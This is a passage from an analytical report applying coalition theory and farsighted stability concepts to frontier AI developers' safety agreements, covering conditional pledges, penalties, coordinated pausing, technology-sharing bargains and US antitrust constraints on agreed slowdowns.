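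This proof relies on a rule in Heitzig's model that cancelling an agreement ends it for all its members and also ends any larger agreement built on it. A developer that cancels a full agreement signed at the outset therefore goes from 3 to 0, unless a new agreement follows. If it could withdraw alone while the other two remained bound, it would go from 3 to 4. Heitzig leaves this kind of individual withdrawal out of the analysis because it undermines a step in the argument. It matters less whether cancellation requires every member's consent or only one's, because a full agreement lasts under either rule once the players have reached it. Heitzig considers cancellation by one member more realistic for countries, and notes that the Paris Agreement lets any party withdraw.

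Three players always reach a full agreement eventually, except in certain ties when one member can cancel alone. A pair can return to no agreement only if one of its members dissolves their agreement, and no player can gain from both forming and dissolving it. Heitzig's public-good players would therefore reach a full agreement through this process, even though none of them would sign under the cartel test.

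Four or more players might keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements. Heitzig shows that such a cycle could not follow a fixed schedule, but it is not known whether a random one could last forever. Very impatient players never find it worthwhile to cancel an agreement. Patient players lose less from delay, so they have more reason to hold out for a larger share. The model assumes that players can always make the side payments needed to divide the gains. Without these payments, a full agreement would still last, but much of the argument that the players would reach one fails.

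### One restrained lab among three

Researchers have seldom applied these ideas to frontier AI developers. The nearest evidence comes from Gan's model of three racing labs, in which one lab can limit its capability research while its two rivals choose their best responses. Without this limit, the labs put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

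| Research share of the restrained lab | Response of each rival | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three adopt the restrained share | Part of the full reduction achieved by one lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down, but only part of the way, and even that is not guaranteed. Gan finds that rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab has at stake apart from it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. The baseline case is exactly on the boundary, so rivals don't respond to a small act of restraint.

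Gan's formulas also show how much a lab would lose by restraining itself alone. In the baseline, each lab's business apart from the prize is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3. Each lab's expected payoff is about 0.48 if all three race. If one lab alone adopts the 0.06 per cent share, its chance of winning the prize falls from one third to about 1 per cent and its expected payoff falls to 0.38, even though a catastrophe becomes less likely. Each rival's expected payoff rises to about 1.0. As in the three-developer example, a developer that is careful alone makes itself worse off and its rivals better off.

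If all three labs adopt the rule, each gets 1.59. Whether a lab would gain by leaving again depends on what the others do. The table gives rough estimates from Gan's formulas and reported risks, assuming the departing lab chooses its best response.

| What the other two labs do | Payoff to the lab that leaves |
|---|---|
| Keep capability research at 0.06% | 2.7 |
| Choose the share that is best for them as a pair, about 4% | 1.3 |
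| Go back to racing separately | 0.48 |

A voluntary pledge would fail in Gan's model because of the gain in the first row. But if a departure released the other two labs to choose a new common share, they would speed up as well, and the lab that left would lose, so all three would sign. The three-developer example has a different outcome because care there is all or nothing, so the remaining pair stays fully careful. A clause that lets the remaining signatories relax their limits could therefore help keep an agreement together, if they learn of a departure in time to respond. The labs in Gan's model could not respond because they cannot change their research shares.

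### Competitors that share data

*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) applies coalition theory to firms that use machine learning, though not to frontier developers or to safety. Each firm can train a better model by pooling its dataset with those of other firms. This lowers its own costs, but also its rivals' costs.

When two firms consider pooling their data, the one with more data is less willing to share it. Tsoy and Konstantinov's formula implies that if the firms compete by choosing how much to sell, their products are perfect substitutes and the learning task is relatively easy, that firm shares only if its rival holds at least 41 per cent of the combined data. The threshold falls to 33 per cent if the products are only half as substitutable. Firms are also more willing to share when the learning task is harder, because extra data then reduces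 costs more.

For larger groups, Tsoy and Konstantinov use a process similar to Bloch's, in which the firm with the most data makes the first proposals. They simulated markets of three and four firms 10,000 times for each setting. The average coalition again shrank as products became more similar or learning became easier.

They also analyse the same firms with the alpha-core and show why it can mislead. Suppose that the first of three firms has far more data than the second, which has far more than the third. An alliance between the first two is in the alpha-core, even though the first firm would earn more if all three were separate. The first firm stays because the second might join the third if the first left. But the second firm would earn less by joining the third than by staying alone, so the first firm's fear is unfounded.

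Membership rules also affect how many developers join. If a data-sharing treaty requires every firm's consent, it succeeds only if the firm with the most data gains from it. If any firm may join and members share only with one another, then in equilibrium every firm with less data than a member also joins.

A firm that leaves a data pool loses access to the others' data and faces stronger rivals, whereas a developer that leaves a safety agreement still benefits from the others' care. Developers could reduce this difference by offering members-only benefits, such as shared safety tools. In the three-developer example, all three would sign if membership gave each an extra benefit worth more than 1, because a developer that left would then lose more than it gained by being fast.

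## What could hold developers to a safety agreement?

A safety agreement binds a developer only if something enforces it, such as a penalty, an outsider with the power to stop work, or a benefit the developer would lose by cheating. The terms matter too, because a developer may be willing to restrain itself only if its rivals do the same.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

Suppose each developer in the basic three-developer example can sign a pledge to be careful. The pledge takes effect only if enough developers sign, and it then binds those that signed. All the others are fast. The table shows a developer's payoff from signing, followed by its payoff from not signing.

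| Signatures needed | Neither rival signs | One rival signs | Both rivals sign | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 or 0 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | Nobody signs |
| 2 | 0 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 3 or 4 | Exactly two sign; nobody signs |
| 3 | 0 or 0 | 0 or 0 | 3 or 0 | All sign; at most one signs |

If the pledge takes effect with one signature, it is unconditional, and a developer always does better by not signing. If it needs all three signatures, signing is never worse than not signing, and it is better by 3 when both rivals sign. All three signing is therefore an equilibrium, with a payoff of 3 each. A developer can sign without trusting its rivals to sign, because the pledge binds it only if they do. In the version with the bonus for unanimous care, a developer had to be more than 71 per cent confident that each rival would take care.

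If the pledge takes effect with two signatures, exactly two developers sign or nobody does. The first outcome matches the cartel test's prediction. If the developers can't agree on who stays out, there is also an equilibrium in which each signs with probability two thirds. The pledge then fails 26 per cent of the time, and each developer's average payoff is 1.78. Requiring fewer signatures therefore makes full cooperation harder to reach.

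### When one developer refuses

Under the unanimity clause, a developer has a reason to sign because it expects a payoff of 0 if it refuses. But after one refusal, the other two can sign a separate pact and get 1 each instead of 0. The developer that refused then gets 4 instead of the 3 it would have got by signing. Refusing therefore has the higher expected payoff if the developer thinks the other two are more than 75 per cent likely to sign their own pact. Their threat to give up on cooperation is empty in the same way as a threat that fails subgame perfection.

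The clause is credible if the members of a smaller pact would be better off without it. Suppose that each careful developer adds 1.4 to everybody's payoff instead of 2, still at a cost of 3 to itself. Three careful developers get 1.2 each, but two would get −0.2 each, so if one refused, the remaining pair would go back to being fast. Nobody therefore gains by refusing. In this example, the clause is credible when the benefit is between 1 and 1.5, because a pact is then worthwhile only if all three developers join.

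With the original benefit of 2, the developers could try to rule out a smaller pact in advance. Each could leave a deposit worth more than 1 with an outsider, who would keep it if the depositor later joined a smaller pact. But if one developer refused to join the full agreement, the remaining pair would still gain a total of 2 by cooperating, and could offer the outsider part of this to return their deposits, so the arrangement works only if the outsider refuses to bargain.

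### Penalties, contracts and laws

Even a pledge everyone has signed needs enforcement, because a developer that secretly breaks it gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3. A penalty of *F* that follows a breach with probability *p* removes this temptation if *pF* is at least 1. If investigators catch one breach in four, the penalty must be at least 4.

In the example, this equals the total harm to the other two developers, who each lose 2 from a breach. A contract that made the offender compensate them would therefore deter a breach if they could prove it at least a quarter of the time. The penalty would have to be much larger if cheating could win the whole market. It should also apply to the breach itself rather than to any resulting disaster, after which the company might be unable to pay or its rivals unable to collect.

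A law can impose the same penalty whether or not the developers agree to it, but it cannot directly bind a developer outside its jurisdiction. If a law makes two of the three developers careful and the third operates abroad, the payoffs are the same as under a two-party pact.

### An auditor whose finding stops everyone

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which a dangerous finding about one developer's model leads others to pause too. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes its five steps:

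1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models and their deployment, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Developers investigate the dangerous capability and add safety precautions.
5. They resume work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

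A developer loses much less by pausing if rivals with similar models pause too. With an outside evaluator, developers also don't have to rely on a rival's claim that a pause is necessary.

However, the scheme could create new incentives to cheat. A developer that is behind loses little by failing a test if its failure also stops the leader. If a rival fails, a developer has a reason to argue that its own models are not similar to the rival's. The agreement would therefore need to define similarity and appoint an evaluator whom the developers could not easily replace.

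Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that independent evaluators can currently look and warn but cannot stop a developer. They propose that each laboratory first publish who can halt its work and how long its safety checks take, which it can do without waiting for rivals. A contract would then give an outside supervisor the authority to stop work, and a law would make the arrangement last. They call a stop authority "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. Publication alone does not change the payoffs in the three-developer example, so only the contract and the law could hold a developer to a pause it wanted to end.

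### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's charter contains a different kind of conditional pledge, the assist clause. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

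The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows why a runner-up's promise to withdraw could matter. With public capabilities and an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chose a safety level of only 0.3. If the runner-up were certain to withdraw and there were no other competitors, the leader could choose complete safety.

But the runner-up would then be tempted to break its promise, because it would get 0 by letting the leader win and almost 0.7 by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. Keeping the promise is in its interest only if enmity is 0.3 or less, and at that level the leader would choose complete safety even without the promise. So in this model, the clause changes the outcome only if it is enforced, or if helping the leader gives the runner-up a large enough share in the leader's success.

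The assist clause would be hard to enforce. Felstead notes that the charter does not define a value-aligned project or specify when one is close to AGI, so there is no clear test of whether OpenAI has violated the clause.

### Technology in return for restraint

A leader can also reward a rival for holding back. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models this as a bargain between two states racing toward transformative AI. Research produces discoveries at random, any of which might be decisive, and can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader gives the laggard one older discovery for each new one the leader makes, except the last. If either state breaks the bargain, both return permanently to their non-cooperative strategies.

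If the leader shares its technology in exchange for the laggard leaving the race, the leader is guaranteed to finish first. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. The gap between them stays constant, so the laggard can still threaten to rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing.

Payments can fail because they don't preserve this threat. If the leader pays in a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and continue its research. If it pays in instalments, its lead grows while the laggard waits. Suppose a laggard four discoveries behind would give up even without payment, so the leader would stop paying at that point. A laggard three behind can foresee this and may prefer to race while it still has a chance. The leader then has less reason to pay at a gap of two if it expects a race at three,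 and the deal can unravel from there.

Stafford and Trager find that sharing works and payments fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is probably far off. Payments can work if discoveries are rare, because the laggard can expect the payments to continue for a long time. In some cases only payments work.

Sharing also depends on the size of the gap. In one example, the payoff is 1 per period for winning and −4 for losing. The two states can sustain the bargain if the laggard is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. At three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing because the laggard is no longer much of a threat. If the payoff for losing is −1 instead, the leader won't share at any gap. A worse payoff for losing can therefore make cooperation possible, because it gives the leader more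 to fear from a race.

This middle range does not cover every case. If ordinary discoveries bring small enough benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, with or without a bargain. If they bring very large benefits, the developers will race however large the gap between them.

Sharing can continue even when developers cannot fully observe each other. If the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, the laggard may still have no reason to cheat when the decisive discovery is far off or accidents would do serious harm. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. But a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share, which the laggard cannot distinguish from cheating.

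Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. They report that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have them. The treaty's effect is hard to isolate, since alliances also discouraged proliferation and some studies have found that states receiving civilian assistance were more likely to seek weapons.

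The model has only two players, and they are states rather than companies. With three developers, even if one laggard agreed with the leader to hold back, the other could keep racing. A bargain between companies would also face a legal problem, because one competitor would be agreeing with another to stay out of part of the market.

### What competition law allows

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harms. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pact to slow capability development as a limit on output, and that a safety motive would then be unlikely to make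 it lawful.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme has four versions, whose legal risks Felstead assesses.

| Version | What holds developers to it | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | High, because it may be illegal *per se* |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help the defence |
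| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for pauses that comply with it |

Except for legislation, stronger commitments tend to carry more legal risk. A unanimity clause works because each developer's restraint depends on its rivals' restraint, but this dependence is also evidence of an agreement. A court is unlikely to enforce a contract that competition law forbids, so an illegal pausing agreement might not bind anyone. Felstead notes that courts do not treat tacit coordination alone as a violation. Firms that pace themselves because each watches the other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, therefore face less legal risk than firms that promise each other that they will.

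Felstead argues that, under the assist clause, OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but that assisting a rival would probably require the rival's consent and could therefore create an agreement to restrict output.

Even public statements can lead to litigation. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI, in a complaint based on the companies' own public statements. The complaint does not establish that an agreement existed.

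Companies can reduce their antitrust risk by cooperating on safety while setting their own development schedules. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing information on model vulnerabilities and incidents to sharing cyber threat information, which the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Talks about release dates, training investment or the pace of development are riskier. But sharing only safety information leaves each developer free to race.

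Lawyers disagree about how far a safety purpose can protect an agreed slowdown from antitrust law. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, believes that agreements to prevent catastrophe increase output and qualify as restraints that support a legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says that competition economists look first at whether output falls, not at the stated motive. He suggests that developers should have emphasised joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence.

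Clubic also describes a European case against carmakers that had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The carmakers paid about a billion dollars in fines. By analogy, a common safety standard is less likely to lead to a similar case if it sets a minimum and leaves each developer free to exceed it.

### Proposals to change the rules

Felstead's 2025 paper considers several ways to give developers more legal certainty:

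- **Research ventures:** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for many joint research projects and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.
- **Information sharing:** Congress could exempt exchanges of information about frontier AI risks, as it did for cyber threats in 2015. This would not necessarily cover a joint slowdown.
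- **Agency guidance:** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could publish guidelines that include a safe harbour for safety research.
- **Business review:** Developers could describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department may decline to say, and a favourable answer doesn't prevent it from suing later.

Guidance and business reviews do not stop private lawsuits, and they do not solve the problem of a developer that refuses to join. A law requiring pauses could address both problems, at least for the developers it covers.

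The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. In 2026, they asked for public comments on new guidance, and in May the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank, urged them to address AI safety specifically. The agencies were still working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

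In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that some coordination on pacing might need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company's safety work with Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

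Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect established companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, instead invited developers to bring their concerns to the department, which was reportedly considering guidance. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse.

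Antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in November. Most of those in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many thought guidance or business review letters would help. One warned that weighing safety against lost competition may conflict with a 1978 Supreme Court decision that rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

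The Justice Department announced new AI guidance on 3 December 2026. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that the guidance concerns how prosecutors will judge companies' internal compliance programmes. That is a separate question from whether rivals may agree to slow down.

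## What changes when developers look several moves ahead?

The test for a Nash equilibrium compares a developer's payoff just before and just after it switches strategy. Developers that watch one another have reason to look further ahead, because one switch may lead to others. Under farsighted solution concepts, a developer therefore evaluates a move by the final outcome of the chain of moves.

Looking several moves ahead requires a different setting from the one in which all three developers choose once and at the same time. Suppose developers A, B and C each declare publicly whether they will be careful or fast. The declarations aren't binding, and the developers can change them as often as they like. Once nobody wants to change their declaration, all three act on what they declared. Only the payoffs from these final choices count.

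The payoffs are the same as in the basic example. Each developer gets 0 if all are fast and 3 if all are careful. If only one is fast, it gets 4 and the other two get 1 each. If only one is careful, it gets −1 and the other two get 2 each.

### The original stable set and its blind spot

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own solution concept was the stable set. It starts from a relation between outcomes. Outcome *y* directly dominates outcome *x* if some coalition S can turn *x* into *y* by changing only its members' choices, and every member gains:

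uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for every i in S.

A set of outcomes K is stable if it meets two conditions:

- **Internal stability:** No outcome in K dominates another outcome in K.
- **External stability:** For every outcome outside K, some outcome in K dominates it.

An outcome is therefore unstable only if a stable outcome beats it. Suppose first that developers can only move alone. All-fast is in the stable set because nobody gains by leaving it. An outcome with one careful developer is not in the set, because that developer gains by switching to fast, which leads to all-fast. The outcomes with two careful developers are in the set, because either careful developer could gain only by moving to an outcome with one careful developer, which is unstable. All-careful is not in the set, because a developer can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by moving to a stable outcome.

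The definition rules out the move away from a careful pair regardless of where it would lead. This causes no problem in the basic example, because if one member of the pair turned fast, the other would follow, and the first would end up with 0 instead of 1. But suppose each careful developer adds only 1.4 to everybody's payoff instead of 2. Each member of a careful pair then gets −0.2. The pair is still stable under the original definition, although either member would do better to turn fast, wait for the other to follow, and finish with 0. The definition also still rules out all-careful, which is now worth 1.2 to each developer, although a developer that turned fast would set off further switches and finish with 0.

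Harsanyi raised this problem in 1974. *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition* argues that the original definition neglects "the destabilizing effect of indirect dominance relations". He supported the argument with a model of the bargaining process, in which players propose divisions of a total payoff until they settle on one. In some games, which he called absolutely stable, looking further ahead makes no difference.

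Another weakness of the original definition is that the basic example has no stable set when groups can move together. If all-careful were in the set, the outcomes with two careful developers would have to be outside it, because each of them dominates all-careful. Something in the set would then have to dominate them, but only outcomes with one careful developer do, and those are excluded because all-careful dominates them. If all-careful were outside the set, some outcome with two careful developers would have to be inside to dominate it. That outcome also dominates all-fast, so nothing in the set would dominate the outcomes with one careful developer. They would therefore have to be in the set too, but two of them dominate the outcome already there. Nisan (2021), in *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, a post on an AI alignment research forum, recalls that the mathematician William Lucas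 found games with no stable set.

### Judging a move by where it ends

Indirect dominance allows for a chain of moves. One outcome indirectly dominates another if a chain of moves leads to it and every mover prefers the end of the chain to the point at which it moves. In symbols, *y* indirectly dominates *x*, written *y* ≫ *x*, if there are outcomes x = x₀, x₁, …, xₘ = y and coalitions S₁, …, Sₘ such that, at every step t, coalition Sₜ can turn xₜ₋₁ into xₜ and

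uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(xₜ₋₁) for every i in Sₜ.

Under indirect dominance, a mover may be worse off right after its own step, as long as it ends up better off than before it moved. A farsighted stable set is a stable set that uses indirect instead of direct dominance. No outcome in the set indirectly dominates another in the set, and every outcome outside the set is indirectly dominated by at least one inside it.

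This corrects the answer for the weaker benefit of 1.4. If developers can only move alone, the farsighted stable set consists of all-fast and all-careful. When only two developers are careful, each would switch to fast, and the first developer to stop being careful when all are careful would know this.

The all-careful outcome is therefore stable when the benefit of care is between 1 and 1.5, because the remaining two developers would also stop being careful if one did. With a larger benefit, those two would stay careful, so the outcome is unstable. A unanimity clause is credible in the same range, but here the developers need no binding pledge.

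### When developers can move together

If the basic benefit is again 2 and any group can change its declarations jointly, all-careful forms a farsighted stable set by itself. The table shows how developers can reach it from every other kind of outcome.

| Starting point | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|
| All-fast | All three turn careful (0 now, 3 at the end) | – |
| Only A careful | B and C turn careful (2 now, 3 at the end) | – |
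| A and B careful, C fast | A and B turn fast (1 now, 3 at the end) | All three turn careful (0 now, 3 at the end) |

The last row depends on foresight. A and B switch to fast, lowering their own payoffs from 1 to 0, because C gets 4 as long as they are careful and would never join them otherwise. Once all three are fast, C no longer gets 4, so it gains from a full agreement.

But the free-riding outcome, in which A and B are careful and C is fast, also forms a farsighted stable set by itself. If all three developers are careful, C turns fast and gets 4 instead of 3. If all three are fast, A and B turn careful together. If only one is careful, it turns fast first, and A and B then agree to be careful.

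The longest chain starts from an outcome with a different free-rider. Suppose A and C are careful and B is fast:

1. C turns fast, giving up 1 in the expectation of 4.
2. A is now careful alone with −1, so it turns fast too.
3. A and B, both at 0, turn careful together for 1 each.

B started with 4 and ends with 1, but it moves only in the last step, when it has 0 and gains from moving.

By symmetry, each of the three outcomes with two careful developers forms a farsighted stable set by itself. The basic example therefore has exactly four such sets, each with a single outcome, and none of them contains all-fast.

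Whether foresight leads to full caution or to a free-rider depends on what the developers expect. If they all expect moves to stop only when everyone is careful, C knows that its gain from switching to fast won't last. If they all expect moves to stop only when C free-rides, A and B have no reason to insist on C's participation. Both expectations are consistent with the payoffs and the definition. C would prefer the second, so it has an incentive to persuade the others that it will never sign.

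All-fast was the coalition-proof equilibrium of the basic example because, without binding promises, each developer would break an agreement to switch to care together. In this setting, the other developers can respond to such a breach before anyone receives a payoff.

These results hold as long as any two developers can negotiate, even if all three can't negotiate together. Starting from all-fast, A can switch to careful alone, lowering its payoff from 0 to −1, if it expects B and C to follow as a pair, each raising its payoff from 2 to 3.

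### When each developer can only move alone

Developers might be unable to coordinate their changes, for example because their lawyers advise them not to discuss the pace of development with rivals. Nakanishi (2007) examines this case in *Purely Noncooperative Farsighted Stable Set in an n-Player Prisoners' Dilemma*. Without coordination, the only farsighted stable set in the basic example contains all-fast and the three outcomes with two careful developers.

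When two developers are careful, either could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by turning fast. It holds back because the other would be left as the only careful developer, with a payoff of −1, and would turn fast too, leaving both with 0. The outcome where every developer is careful is ruled out because C can turn fast and keep a payoff of 4. A and B won't punish C by turning fast, since each would lose its payoff of 1 and they could not arrange a joint return to care.

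All-fast is in the set because no chain of single moves leads out of it. To prove this, Nakanishi supposes that some developers in a chain turn from fast to careful, and considers the last one to do so. That developer must prefer the end of the chain to its position just before switching, which is possible only if more developers are careful at the end. Nobody turns careful after it, so its own switch must be the last move in the chain. But turning careful as the last move lowers its payoff, so it would not switch. In a prisoner's dilemma with single moves, foresight can keep careful developers from turning fast, but it cannot lead fast developers to turn careful.

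Foresight therefore has less effect here than when groups can move. It adds the careful pairs to the Nash prediction but does not remove all-fast. The original stable set happened to contain the same four outcomes, but the pairs belonged to it regardless of whether a defector would lose.

### Optimistic and pessimistic movers

A farsighted stable set assumes that developers are optimistic and move if at least one chain of later moves would end in a stable outcome they prefer. The largest consistent set, which Chwe (1993) proposed in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, assumes that they are pessimistic and move only if every stable outcome that might follow would be better for them.

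A set L is consistent if it contains exactly those outcomes from which every possible deviation is deterred. In symbols, *x* belongs to L exactly when, for every coalition S and every outcome *y* that S can bring about from *x*, there is an outcome *z* in L such that

z = y or z ≫ y, and uᵢ(z) ≤ uᵢ(x) for at least one i in S.

Under this condition, the moves may stop at once, at *y*, or continue to *z*. The coalition does not move if even one member might end up no better off. The largest consistent set contains every other consistent set. According to *Farsighted coalitional stability of price leadership cartel* (Kamijo and Muto, 2008), Chwe proved that this largest set is never empty if the number of outcomes is finite, and that it contains every farsighted stable set.

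In the basic example with joint moves, the largest consistent set contains all-careful and the three outcomes with two careful developers. At all-careful, C might switch to fast and keep a payoff of 4. But A and B might respond by switching to fast, and all three could then return to careful, leaving C with its original 3. That possibility is enough to deter C. At an outcome with two careful developers, each possible deviation could likewise lead back to the same outcome.

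All-fast is excluded because nothing deters the three developers from turning careful together. Once they are all careful, they can stay there or move on to an outcome where one developer free-rides. Even then, the developers that stay careful get 1, which is better than the 0 they get under all-fast.

The two concepts give different results in the version with a bonus for unanimous care, where each developer gets 5 if all three are careful. If developers can again only move alone, all-careful is the only farsighted stable outcome. From all-fast, A turns careful and drops to −1, B follows and drops from 2 to 1, and C follows because 5 is better than 4. Each moves because it foresees the final payoff of 5. The largest consistent set also includes all-fast, because a pessimistic developer there considers that the others might not follow and that it would then have to switch back, having gained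 nothing.

The table compares the versions of the example. Where several farsighted stable sets exist, "or" separates them.

| Version | Who can move | Farsighted stable sets | Largest consistent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, benefit 2 | Single developers | All-fast together with the three two-careful outcomes | The same four outcomes |
| Basic, benefit 2 | Groups too | All-careful, or any one two-careful outcome | All-careful and the three two-careful outcomes |
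| Benefit 1.4 | Single developers | All-fast together with all-careful | The same two outcomes |
| Benefit 1.4 | Groups too | All-careful | All-careful |
| Bonus for unanimous care | Single developers | All-careful | All-careful and all-fast |
| Bonus for unanimous care | Groups too | All-careful | All-careful |

An alternative is what Kamijo and Muto call the farsighted core, the set of outcomes that no other outcome indirectly dominates. In the basic example with joint moves, this set is empty because all-careful and the two-careful outcomes dominate one another. Kamijo and Muto report that it is always empty in a prisoner's dilemma with joint moves. When developers must move alone, it contains only all-fast.

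### More than three developers

The results for the example follow from general theorems about prisoner's dilemmas with any number of players. The theorems assume that each player always does better by being fast, that all players would rather everyone be careful than everyone be fast, and that each additional careful player benefits the others.

Akihiro Suzuki and Shigeo Muto proved the main result for joint moves in 2005. As Kamijo and Muto restate it, every outcome that is both Pareto-efficient and individually rational forms a farsighted stable set by itself, and there are no other farsighted stable sets except in degenerate cases. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure no matter what the others did. In the example, that amount is 0.

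Tokyo Tech News (2009) summarised the theorem as showing that, if agents are farsighted, the only stable outcomes are in general Pareto-efficient. This is true only if groups can move together. Nakanishi's theorem covers players who move individually. It assumes the same kind of payoffs, with no ties between a careful player's payoff and a fast player's. Under these assumptions, there is exactly one farsighted stable set, and it always includes the outcome in which every player is fast and at least one Pareto-efficient outcome.

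Nakanishi also gives a rule for finding the set. Write C(h) for the payoff to a careful player when *h* players are careful, and D(h) for the payoff to a fast one. The first stable number of careful players is h₀ = 0. Each later one is the smallest number *h* for which

C(h) > D(hₜ₋₁).

A careful player would then rather stay at *h* than join a chain of departures that ends at the previous stable number. In the basic example, two is stable because C(2) = 1 exceeds D(0) = 0. No larger number is stable, because C(3) = 3 is less than D(2) = 4.

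With more developers and the same benefit of 2, the two theorems give the following numbers of careful developers.

| Developers | Careful in stable outcomes, single moves | Careful in stable outcomes, joint moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0, 2 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 0, 2 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 10 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 | 9 or 10 |

If developers can only move alone, the outcome where all are careful is stable with four developers but not with three or five. As with Ray and Vohra's binding agreements, this is because a first departure would lead to a second only when there are four.

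With ten developers, the cartel test predicted two signatories, but many more developers can be careful if they look ahead. If groups can move together, at most one of the ten is fast. If they can't, all ten may be careful or all ten may be fast, and the theorem doesn't establish which is more likely.

The largest consistent set is harder to describe. Kamijo and Muto report that Suzuki and Muto found it to contain all individually rational outcomes "under some conditions". The conditions matter, because all-fast is individually rational in the three-developer example, yet the largest consistent set excludes it when groups can move. With ten developers, the set contains only outcomes in which at least eight are careful, although two careful developers are enough to give everybody more than 0.

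Searches for this reference found no published application of farsighted stable sets or the largest consistent set to AI developers, so the examples here illustrate the theorems and are not fitted to actual labs. Kamijo and Muto study a similar problem, in which firms may join a cartel that raises the price, and outsiders earn more than members. As in the prisoner's dilemma, every Pareto-efficient cartel forms a farsighted stable set by itself, so a large cartel can last even though each member would rather be outside. But a cartel is easier to start than a safety agreement, because a firm that forms a cartel alone earns more than it would with no cartel, whereas a developer that is careful alone loses.

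### More than two levels of care

A real developer can choose how careful to be. *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Suzuki and Muto, 2000) examines two players who each choose from a continuous range of strategies between defection and cooperation. Each strategy is a probability of cooperating, which the paper treats as an approximation to a game with many alternatives.

Call the strategies levels of care between 0 and 1. In their numerical case, a player with care level *s* whose rival has care level *r* gets

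1 − *s* + 4*r*.

Each player gets a payoff of 1 if neither takes any care and 4 if both are fully careful. Taking care lowers a player's own payoff by up to 1 and raises its rival's by up to 4, so each player prefers to take none, whatever the other does.

When players can choose only full care or no care, the result depends on whether they can move jointly. If they can, the farsighted stable set and the largest consistent set each contain only the outcome where both players take full care. If they can only move alone, each set also contains the outcome where neither takes any care. With continuous levels of care, the concepts lead to quite different results.

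If players can move jointly, a typical farsighted stable set contains a single outcome, in which one player is fully careful and the other has a care level above one quarter. For example, care levels of 1 and 0.5 give payoffs of 2 and 4.5, respectively. If the other player's level is exactly one quarter, the fully careful player gets 1, the same as if neither took any care, and the stable set also includes the outcome with no care.

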